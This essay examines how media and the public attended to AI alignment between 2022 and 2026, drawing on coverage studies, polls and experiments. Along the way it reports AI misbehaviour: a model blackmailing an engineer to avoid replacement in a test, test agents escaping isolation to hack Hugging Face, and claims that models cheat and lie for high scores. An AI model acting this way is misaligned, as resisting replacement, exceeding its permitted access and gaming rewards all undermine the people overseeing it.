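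In January 2022 OpenAI published a method for training language models to follow instructions, and described it as alignment. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained a model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the researchers trained the first model by reinforcement learning, using the second model's predictions as the reward. The reward was therefore learned from people's judgements, whereas the *CoastRunners* program had been trained on the game's own score. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a model over a hundred times larger that had not been.

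Data for these years are incomplete. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, found that papers on AI safety roughly quadrupled between 2017 and 2022, but they still made up only about 2 per cent of AI research, and its definition of AI safety covered much more than alignment. Media coverage of AI in general may have shrunk. According to Ryazanov and colleagues, Nguyen and Hekman found fewer articles after 2018 in the four outlets they studied. The share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life hardly changed, from 37 per cent in 2021 to 38 per cent in 2022.

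### ChatGPT and the six months after it

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with nearly the same method. The product that made AI a daily news subject therefore came partly from alignment research.

Ryazanov and colleagues compared the six months before the launch with the six months after it. They searched 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. After removing duplicates and irrelevant pages, they had 5,846 articles, with 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. They then used software to label the situations described in each sentence. The label "Warning", for example, means that a speaker is alerting somebody to something. Linguists call these labels semantic frames, but they apply to single sentences and are not frames in Entman's sense. The researchers selected the labels connected with danger, and two people independently read 400 sentences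 with those labels, half from each period.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Articles about AI per month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with at least one danger-related label | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger-related sentences with AI as the source of danger (first reader, second reader) | 35%, 31% | 64%, 67.5% |
| Danger-related sentences about broad or unspecified threats from AI (first reader, second reader) | 13%, 16% | 28%, 30.5% |

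Coverage rose more than sixfold according to the monthly figures, although the paper's abstract reports a tenfold rise. This growth accounts for most of the increase in alarming articles. Based on the percentages, about 300 articles had a danger-related label before the launch and about 2,260 had one after it. If the share had stayed at 37.7 per cent, there would still have been about 1,900 after the launch.

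The sentences themselves changed more. AI was the source of danger in about a third of the danger-related sentences before ChatGPT and in about two thirds afterwards. Much of the increase came from mentions of specific abuses, such as email fraud and cheating in school exams, which are failures of the user rather than of the system's goals. Most of the rest came from unexplained references to "AI risks" or "AI dangers". Some of these may have referred to alignment, but readers could not have known.

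This comparison is limited because the researchers found their articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, and left out *The New York Times* and other newspapers that charge for access. They also do not claim that ChatGPT caused the change in language. The second period includes the first big campaign to slow AI down, so their figures cannot separate the chatbot's effect from the campaign's.

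### Two letters and a summit

In an open letter published on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, but no major laboratory agreed to the pause. Complying would have required companies to give something up, whereas nobody had needed to oppose the institute's 2015 letter, which called for research.

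The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published an even shorter appeal on 30 May. Its single sentence said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, along with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field. The appeal did not explain why AI might cause extinction and, like Hawking's article nine years earlier, described the stakes without mentioning a machine's objectives.

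Governments were more specific in November 2023, when 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the European Union at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. It warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a subject that diplomats had not been discussing ten years earlier.

Several measures of attention to AI jumped in 2023. The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 to 52 per cent. Stanford's AI Index counted 2,175 mentions of AI in the world's legislatures, up from 1,247 in 2022. In April, 46 per cent of Americans told the polling company YouGov that they were at least somewhat concerned AI would end the human race. Only the YouGov question comes close to the subject of alignment, because a legislator who mentions AI may be discussing something unrelated,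 such as farm machinery.

Discussion was also turning to how fast AI should be developed. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on 30 interviews with AI professionals in 2021, another 27 in 2023, and a software analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. It identifies three main debates. The first was about whether AI comes from rules that experts design or from abilities that emerge at large scale, and the second was about whether a system is a tool or something like a mind. The third was about how to use AI, particularly whether to slow its development down or speed it up.

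Anthis and colleagues interviewed 57 professionals to understand how people make sense of AI, so their study cannot show how many people took each side. But their finding may help explain why speed got more attention than objectives. Anyone can have an opinion on whether companies are going too fast, while judging whether a company has given its system the right objective takes specialist knowledge.

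### Which risks the press covered

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) has the best count of the risks that newspapers reported after ChatGPT. It draws on English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024. The language model GPT-4o found 16,312 articles, from 27 countries, that reported negative effects, and sorted those effects into categories. One article could fall into several categories.

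| Category | Share of articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Lost jobs, deception, political manipulation |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy, discrimination, copyright |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Overreliance, harm to mental health |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Abusive or violent material |
| Existential | 7.2% | Extinction, loss of control, misalignment |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy use, carbon emissions |

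The existential category, which included misalignment, had about 1,180 articles, less than 3 per cent of the 42,853 articles about AI in the full sample. Economic risks, which Allaham and colleagues counted as societal, appeared in three and a half times as many articles as existential risks. So the press wrote much more about jobs than about extinction, even in the two years when extinction first became front-page news.

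The real share for alignment is probably lower still. In a test on 1,060 effects that two of the researchers had sorted by hand, GPT-4o put nearly 15 per cent into a plainly wrong category. Mistakes like these inflate rare categories more than common ones, as was also true of mistakes by the workers Fast and Horvitz paid.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second study by the same team, shows how much the results depend on the categories used. It examined 12,385 articles from six countries, using categories from a list of risks compiled at MIT. "AI system safety, failures and limitations" appeared in 20 per cent of the American articles, compared with 37 per cent for socioeconomic and environmental risks. The 20 per cent can't be compared directly with the first study's much lower figure for alignment, because the category covers chatbots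 that give unreliable answers as well as machines that escape human control. Coverage in this category could therefore grow without any new articles about alignment. Left-leaning American outlets wrote more about unreliable chatbots, and right-leaning ones wrote more about catastrophe.

### The lull of 2024 and 2025

Attention did not keep growing at the pace of 2023. Pew's figure was 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025. YouGov's was 43 per cent in June 2025, slightly lower than two years earlier. The AI Index found that legislators mentioned AI 21 per cent more often in 2024 than in 2023. Its earlier edition, published before the index revised its method, had found an increase of nearly three quarters from 2022 to 2023.

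In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new team for aligning superintelligence, but it disbanded the team in May 2024. Governments retreated further from AI safety. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, which had required developers to report their safety tests. At the Paris summit in February, Vice President JD Vance said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", and France promoted €109 billion of AI investment. That month Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and Google dropped its 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons. The summits' names changed too, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in 2026.

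However, journalists were getting better material on alignment itself. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 read emails at a fictional company. The emails said that an engineer, also fictional, was about to replace the model and was having an affair. In 84 per cent of runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead, even when the emails said the new model shared its values. Reporters could now write about attempted blackmail by a real product, whereas Omohundro had only been able to offer them an imaginary chess robot.

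Campaigners found a bigger audience too. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a bestseller that September. In October the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed it.

### July to September 2026

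The alignment story with the greatest effect began on 11 July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them.

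The attack gave general readers a real example of the problem that Wiener had illustrated with his bottle factory. A psychologist's November opinion article in Common Dreams, *The Gordian Knot of AI Alignment*, quotes the journalist Fareed Zakaria's account of it. OpenAI had trained the agents to be persistent, collaborative and resourceful, which all sound like virtues. Because they were persistent, the agents kept looking for ways to succeed after they should have stopped, and because they were collaborative, they found unauthorised ways to communicate. The article also says that misaligned AI got considerable media attention in July.

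AI company employees published an open letter that month called "Pacing the Frontier", but public attention peaked in September, after a resignation. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September, saying that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent. According to Mediafax's *Cât de real este riscul ca inteligența artificială să distrugă omenirea?*, a Romanian news report, Coxon's post had over 100 million views in a day. A view can mean only a glance, but no earlier warning about AI had spread as widely.

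On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted companies to host outside evaluators, the industry to coordinate its pace, and governments to cooperate internationally. Anthropic immediately committed to hosting evaluators. Mediafax reports that Amodei wanted to slow the most advanced development, not stop it, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported him. Amodei and Altman briefed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September, according to the Associated Press.

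Six days later, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The accord was something of a concession from Trump, who had called the warnings a hoax, but it left companies to supervise themselves and did not slow AI development.

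Much of the September coverage was about extinction and speed, and it did not always help readers judge either. Linehan (2026) wrote in an Irish Times media column, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, that the coverage left people "uncomfortably short on answers".

### What the polls found

Polls in September and October 2026 found widespread worry about AI, but how much depended on the question. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity. In a poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos a month later, only 33 per cent said there was a high risk of extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. These results are compatible, since people can believe that AI could end the world without thinking it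 likely.

Besides the risk of extinction, 73 per cent of respondents to the ABC poll saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, 65 per cent of it eliminating many jobs, 62 per cent of people losing the ability to make their own decisions, and 54 per cent of greater inequality. Hacking may have come first because of the summer's break-ins, which were alignment failures. But the question did not specify whether a person or a machine would decide to do the hacking, so the 73 per cent cannot all count as concern about alignment.

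A poll question about human control comes closer to alignment. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in October about eight in ten American adults told the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a truck driver in Minnesota whose main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job. Only about half of respondents gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too fast. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans wanted development slowed but not stopped, which was also Amodei's position.

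It is less clear how much September changed people's minds, because most of these questions were new or worded differently from earlier ones. One exception is a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Kommersant's *«Ажиотаж вокруг ИИ напоминает финансовый пузырь»*, a Russian review of the foreign press. In that poll, the share of people who thought AI was bad for society had risen slightly over the previous month. Nearly three quarters said AI companies should do more to reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

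### October to December 2026

Local politicians took up the subject in October. A photograph in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) shows a small group with placards outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety.

In November Paul Christiano gave three public lectures on the risk of AI taking over, presenting the full argument about wrong objectives to a general audience. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) reproduces them. Christiano helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, later led safety work at the American government's main AI agency, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. He argued that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating,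 the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He put the chance of a takeover at about 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and thought they should probably slow down immediately.

The Australian government went further than a voluntary accord. The OECD's *AIM*, a monitor that collects news reports of harm from AI, records on 10 November that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had announced an AI safety regulator, after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website in June. The regulator would set strict standards, make companies report incidents quickly and impose penalties. (Software writes the monitor's summaries, so the details need some caution.)

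The companies did not slow down much. *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an issue of a weekly digest, lists the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and a METR report on the acceleration of AI research as two of the week's three big stories. The next issue, *AI #195*, reports new models from OpenAI and Google, and a protest at Anthropic on 19 November, the day the company first sold shares to the public.

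### What stayed the same

The OECD reports on its monitor that AI incidents are getting more media attention but make up a smaller share of all AI news than before. To illustrate with invented numbers, if stories about harm rose from 100 of 1,000 AI stories in one month to 800 of 10,000 in a month a few years later, there would be eight times as many of them, but their share would have fallen from 10 to 8 per cent.

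Zero Hedge's *AI Content 'Incidents' Skyrocket*, a third-hand account of the monitor's data, reports that monthly incidents involving AI content rose from about 50 in early 2020 to over 200 in early 2024 and nearly 500 in January 2026. The monitor's full list is longer because it also includes hazards that have not yet done any damage. According to the OECD, the list grew from about 18,935 entries on 10 November 2026 to about 19,565 by 2 December, or by nearly 30 a day.

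OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor relies on a company that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Twenty articles about one deepfake therefore count once, as does a single article about another. These figures measure how many different harms the press reported, not how much readers saw of each. For example, the Hugging Face attack could be on front pages for a week without adding many entries.

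Very little of the monitor's content is about alignment. The 17 newest entries on 10 November included deepfake shopping scams in Serbia, job cuts at the airline Qantas, restrictions on data centres in Norway and pupils in South Korea who had cheated in exams with smart glasses. Only the entry on Australia's regulator was about an agent that had escaped its limits. Another entry described a similar but smaller problem, in which Anthropic's Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes when he asked for routine editing. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted the monitor's reports into 14 themes and found that some grew as a share of coverage, some shrank, and others came and went. The examples in its summary are synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health.

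Even warnings of existential risk sometimes reached the public as business news. In late September the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic, then worth almost $1 trillion, had told investors its technology might pose "existential risks to humanity". The warning came from the prospectus for its share sale. Nearly a third of the prospectus covered risks, according to Kommersant's review. A researcher who sorted articles by topic, as Chuan and colleagues did, could reasonably classify the *Financial Times* report as business.

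The American government still put growth and competition first. Ortutay and Sanders report that Trump argued against slowing down because China might gain an advantage. *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech report on the ABC poll from iDNES.cz, quotes a White House spokeswoman who said the president was determined to keep America ahead in superintelligence while protecting consumers. Less than two weeks before the November elections, AI had become an issue in close races for governor and senator, but the candidates argued largely about data centres. About two thirds of Americans opposed building more of them.

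### The complaint that money bought the alarm

Several critics think attention to extinction grew because it served somebody's interests. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and military uses of AI while technology executives get very rich. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, blames the press for letting the industry persuade it to cover doomsday. On this view, the warnings are another information subsidy, and an especially useful one because they make the technology seem powerful enough to be worth a lot of money.

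Others blame the funders. *أيديولوجيا الخوف.. الجانب المظلم لذعر الذكاء الاصطناعي*, in the newspaper Al Bayan, summarises a *Washington Post* column by Jason Willick. Willick thinks effective altruism, the movement to do the most good with limited resources, drives much of the panic. He considers its followers sincere but fears that their predictions could help bring about the dangers they describe. The sums involved were large. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute tokens worth about $665 million in 2021, roughly 60 times Farquhar's forecast for the whole field's spending in 2017. The Center for AI Safety received $6.5 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange in 2022. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding AI advisers in congressional offices through another non-profit.

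These gifts paid for the letters of 2023 and for people who could answer reporters' questions, so the critics are right that money mattered, but it explains the timing less well. Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, and attention rose afterwards. Buterin's gift arrived almost two years before the pause letter. Attention jumped when the public got a chatbot and again when agents broke into a company, not when donors gave money. The other side also had plenty of money. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others announced over $100 million for a political group that opposes strict AI laws.

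The charge that companies gained from the alarm is harder to dismiss, because Amodei published his essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, but it fits the other events of 2026 poorly. Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, revealed it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, so OpenAI did not stage the story as DeepMind had staged the AlphaGo match. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves if investors sue, which makes it an odd place for hype. Coxon publicly attacked his employer and, Mowshowitz reports, later pledged to donate his equity.

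In the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Michael Vermeer of the research institute RAND calls predictions of extinction "prophecies" because each depends on assumptions that nobody can test. He and his colleagues studied three ways AI might cause extinction and concluded that nuclear weapons could not do it in the scenarios they examined, but they could not rule out engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the atmosphere. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute makes a similar point about testability in Vesti.bg's *Наистина ли изкуственият интелект ще убие всички ни?*. In the same article, Nate Soares and Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, reply that a much more capable system might trick a person into making a virus, or use an automated laboratory to make its own. This answers the complaint that software cannot act in the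 physical world, but not Khlaaf's objection, because neither reply describes an observation that would prove it wrong.

The *Los Angeles Times* commentary also argues that people should worry about humans, not machines. It says the agents that went on hacking sprees were still under the control of their developers, who had encouraged the behaviour and stopped paying attention. The claim about control is doubtful, because OpenAI needed days to discover what its agents had done. But the claim about the developers' conduct is very close to what Wiener and Russell had warned about. The article therefore gives a fair description of the alignment problem, even though it could convince readers that the alarm was nonsense.

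## Where the explanations part, and what tests them

Companies and economists may have chosen the subjects of the debate before 2018, AI researchers may have seen no problem worth raising, or people may have argued about values under other names. Much of the evidence for any one of these explanations also fits the other two. But they predict different things about what raised attention, what the public already thought, whether one worry pushes out another, and why the coverage had the tone it did.

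### Capable machines or campaigners

If the public heard little about alignment because there was nothing yet to align, attention should have grown when more capable systems arrived. But if the reason was that nobody supplied material about it, the growth should have come when campaigners gained funding, celebrity support and open letters to sign.

Attention grew in 2014 and 2015, years before anyone could use a general-purpose system, so advocacy probably caused some of the growth. Chuan and colleagues' sample of American newspaper articles has 10 from 2014 and 24 from 2015. Hawking's article, Bostrom's book and the first open letter all appeared in those years. But deep learning was also spreading quickly, and Google had just bought DeepMind. The articles' topics don't separate the two causes. Science and technology was the main topic of 11 of the 24 articles from 2015, the only year in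 which it was the single most common topic, but that heading could cover a letter about research priorities as easily as a new image-recognition program.

In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and nobody organised a public letter on the scale of the two from 2015. Business was the main topic of 28 of the sample's 67 articles from 2016. AlphaGo can't account for the whole rise in coverage, but AI evidently could get into the news without a new campaign, often as a business story.

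*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) proposes that ChatGPT brought interest and investment, and that the faster development that followed made people worry about existential risk. It offers this explanation in reply to critics who think talk of extinction created the excitement about AI. The explanation fits the order of events, but so does a mixed account in which ChatGPT gave campaigners an audience they had lacked.

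Researchers could test this by dividing the articles Ryazanov and colleagues already collected, which cover the six months after ChatGPT's release, into those published before and after the pause letter of 22 March 2023. If unspecified warnings about AI were already common in the 16 weeks before the letter, the letter can't have caused them. A jump in such warnings at the end of March would be harder to interpret, because OpenAI released GPT-4 only eight days before the letter.

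### What people told pollsters

Newspapers might have ignored alignment because their readers didn't care about it. Pollsters had asked several related questions by 2018. Lucy Obozintsev's thesis, *From Skynet to Siri*, describes polls by Monmouth University, CBS News and Morning Consult, and Chuan and colleagues cite one by the Pew Research Center. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) cite the European Commission's Eurobarometer and report their own June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults.

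| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, 2015 | How worried are you about AI posing a threat to humanity? | Very 16%, somewhat 28%, not too 28%, not at all 27% |
| CBS News, 2016 | What do you think of advancing the field of AI? | Important 53%, unnecessary 20%, dangerous 15%, would make God angry 4% |
| Morning Consult, 2017 | Is artificial intelligence "humanity's greatest threat"? | Agree 50%, disagree 31% |
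| Pew, 2017 | Will advances in robotics and AI lead to more inequality? | 76% worried that they would |
| Eurobarometer, 2017 | Do robots and AI "require careful management"? | Agree 88%, disagree 7% |
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 | Will machines that outdo people at most work be good or bad for humanity? | Bad 34%, good 26%, don't know 18% |

Most of the questions are paraphrases, but they are close enough to the originals to show that some people were worried. In 2015, 44 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat worried about AI as a threat to humanity. In April 2023, after ChatGPT and much more coverage, YouGov found 46 per cent at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The pollsters and the wording differed, so the two-point gap is not meaningful, but the figures are strikingly close. Many people already had this fear in 2015, or were at least ready to express it when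 asked.

It is unclear how much respondents meant by it. In the Morning Consult poll, half agreed that AI was humanity's greatest threat, but only 38 per cent said it was unsafe, so at least 12 per cent agreed with the first statement without calling AI unsafe. People tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, especially on subjects they know little about, and nearly half of these respondents had heard little or nothing about AI. In the Monmouth poll, only 12 per cent had heard or read a lot about recent developments in the field.

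Zhang and Dafoe's survey shows the same gap between worry and priority. They defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person at each task. The Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of the same study, gives the wording of the question in the table: "How positive or negative do you expect the overall impact" on humanity to be "in the long run?" Twelve per cent chose the worst answer, "extremely bad", which mentioned possible human extinction, and another 22 per cent chose "on balance bad".

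But each respondent had also rated five global risks from a list of 15 for likelihood over ten years and for severity. Harm from AI and harm from synthetic biology came near the bottom on both. The Center for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI* suggests that the average American may not have regarded AI as a serious risk, or that people may have expected the harm to come more than ten years later. The second explanation fits a little poorly with the median respondent's forecast of a 54 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence within ten years. Both explanations need some caution because people seem to have guessed towards the middle of the scale. Their average answers imply that about eight of the 15 disasters would happen within a decade.

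#### Jobs, control or both

People worried about whichever danger the pollster raised. Pew asked about machines doing human jobs and found more concern than enthusiasm. Monmouth asked about a threat to humanity and also found plenty of concern. Zhang and Dafoe gave respondents a list of 13 problems that governments and companies might have to manage. Respondents ranked surveillance, fake content, cyber attacks and data privacy highest, ahead of both lost jobs and machines with the wrong goals.

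That ranking is good evidence for the view that people were debating values under other names. It fits less well with the idea that newspapers set the public's worries, because business was the leading topic in the newspapers and jobs should then have come near the top. (June 2018 was also three months after the Cambridge Analytica story, which must have helped privacy.)

Open-ended questions give a different picture again. In March 2018 Obozintsev asked 176 communication students at an American university, aged about 20, what they thought of when they heard or read about AI. Most answers expressed concern about a threat to humanity, including "Robot apocalypse", "Skynet" and machines that people could no longer control. The students don't represent the American public, but they answered in their own words rather than choosing from a list. Their idea of losing control came largely from films,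 so it isn't evidence that they had thought about wrongly specified objectives.

The public also doesn't seem to have taken its opinion of advanced AI from the experts. Zhang and Dafoe compared their respondents' views with those of the researchers in Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey, on a scale from −2 (extremely bad) to 2 (extremely good). The researchers averaged 0.08 and the public −0.17. Reassuring interviews with well-known scientists may have kept alignment out of public debate, but they did not make people feel reassured.

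Thirty-nine per cent of men supported developing high-level machine intelligence, compared with 25 per cent of women. Support was 47 per cent in households earning over $100,000 and 24 per cent in those earning under $30,000. The doubters therefore weren't mostly affluent men, which is what Kate Crawford had suggested in 2016 about people who worried about superintelligence. But people can oppose a technology without fearing that it will escape control, and poorer respondents may have been thinking about their jobs.

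None of these polls measured interest. A person can tell an interviewer that AI threatens humanity and not think about it again for a year. Gallup has long asked Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. A similar question about technology, asked every year, would be a better guide to interest, as would newspapers' records of which AI articles people finished reading. An editor who saw readers abandon stories about machines' goals would have had a good reason to print fewer of them.

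### Whether one worry pushes out another

Critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If they are right, stories about growth and jobs would have drawn attention away from alignment in the same way before 2018. Experimenters can test whether discussing one AI issue draws attention away from another.

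Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran the best test. They recruited 10,800 people online, all in the United States except for 1,500 British participants, for three experiments between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about catastrophic risks from AI, another read five about immediate risks, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the second and third experiments, how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

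Reading headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as modestly more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The crucial question was whether the same headlines lowered concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

| Rating of immediate harms | Effect of catastrophe headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|
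| Capability, first experiment (1 to 5) | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, third experiment (1 to 5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood, second experiment (1 to 10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, third experiment (1 to 10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, second experiment (1 to 10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, third experiment (1 to 10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the chance of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look convincing by luck. Only the fifth row suggests distraction, and its P value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The third experiment, which was larger and had each person rate every outcome, didn't reproduce that result. Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophes, and more likely to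 do so, whichever headlines they had read.

So a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias. That doesn't mean one subject never displaces another, because a survey respondent can rate every danger highly, but an editor can't fit every story on the front page. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, citing Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. It concludes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

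Obozintsev's framing experiment dates from the right period but is much weaker. She edited a *New York Times* article about emotion-recognition software into four versions. One stressed benefits, such as better medical treatment, and another stressed dangers, which she called the Pandora's box frame. The third included both passages and the fourth neither. She randomly assigned the 176 students to versions and asked about their feelings and opinions.

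The only significant result was an interaction. Students who read both passages felt more positive than the passages' separate effects would predict (P = 0.03). Obozintsev suggested that admitting the dangers made the benefits more believable. She may be right, but she tested eleven or twelve outcomes for three effects each, and with more than thirty tests, one or two should fall below 0.05 by chance. She also didn't check whether students had read the article. Even a flawless version of the experiment would provide little evidence about alignment, because the machines in her Pandora's box text do exactly what their owners want. The dangers it describes are insurers raising fees for depressed customers and employers reprimanding bored staff.

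In a small experiment, Zhang and Dafoe gave some respondents a message about AI's threat to humanity before asking about military investment and cooperation with China. The message didn't change their policy preferences.

None of these experiments tested whether economic stories reduce concern about alignment, which is the kind of crowding out that matters for the years before 2018. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment comes closest because one group read about AI's benefits. The data are public, so researchers could compare that group's ratings of catastrophic risk with the control group's. A proper test would give one group articles on AI's effects on growth and jobs for a week or more, as Iyengar and colleagues did with doctored television news. A second group would read about machines that pursue the wrong objective, and a third would read nothing about AI. Everyone would then name the most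 important questions about AI before seeing any list. If the first group named machine goals less often than the third, economic coverage would itself have crowded out some concern about alignment.

### AI or the habits of the press

The tone of AI coverage may come from what AI is like or from how newspapers write about everything. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, tried to separate these explanations by comparing regions. They collected 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024, from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They added 4,000 articles that their search had returned but were not really about AI. They used two language models to summarise the moral of each story in a sentence and reduce it to a few keywords, such as "risk", "privacy" or "progress".

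North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than articles from elsewhere to have a cautionary moral. When Piper and Pearman compared articles with the same sentiment (negative, neutral or positive), the gap fell to 5.0 points. North American articles on other subjects were also more often negative, at a predicted 41 per cent against 15 to 25 per cent elsewhere. Piper and Pearman concluded that a general negativity in North American news accounted for much of its caution about AI.

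The published prompts make this conclusion doubtful. To measure sentiment, the researchers asked the models how a story represented AI, or what its stance on AI was, not how gloomy the article was overall. A story that represents AI negatively will tend to have a cautionary moral, so comparing articles with the same sentiment removes part of the difference that needs explaining. The question makes even less sense for the 4,000 articles that weren't about AI. The 10 points that disappeared might reflect a gloomy press, or just more negative stories about AI. Rating the general tone of articles that never mention AI, with a prompt that doesn't mention it either, would distinguish between these explanations.

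By their figures, North American articles about AI were less negative than the comparison articles, 33 per cent against 41. Researchers found a similar pattern in earlier years, when coverage of AI was favourable while headlines in general grew more negative. A general habit of negative reporting can't explain this, but journalists may tend to treat new technologies favourably.

Coverage of other technologies suggests there is such a habit. Obozintsev cites Nisbet and Lewenstein (2002), who found that American coverage of biotechnology was strongly favourable, with an "overwhelming absence of controversy". They attributed this to journalists' reliance on scientists, companies and government for information, much as other researchers later explained coverage of AI.

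Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the molecular scale, is an even closer parallel because it also raised fears of a runaway machine. In the "grey goo" scenario, tiny self-copying devices consume everything around them. British newspapers covered the scenario extensively in 2003, after reports that Prince Charles was worried about nanotechnology. In a 2005 study of British newspapers, cited by Chuan and colleagues, Anderson and colleagues argued that the press helps set the first limits of debate about such a technology. But newspapers need not determine what the public thinks. In a 2005 experiment by Michael Cobb, which Obozintsev describes, Americans stayed positive about nanotechnology even after reading about its risks.

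An editor who remembered the grey goo scare about nanotechnology may well have seen Hawking's and Musk's warnings about AI as the same story about a different technology. If so, alignment got little serious coverage partly because it resembled that earlier scare, regardless of what AI researchers or companies said about it.

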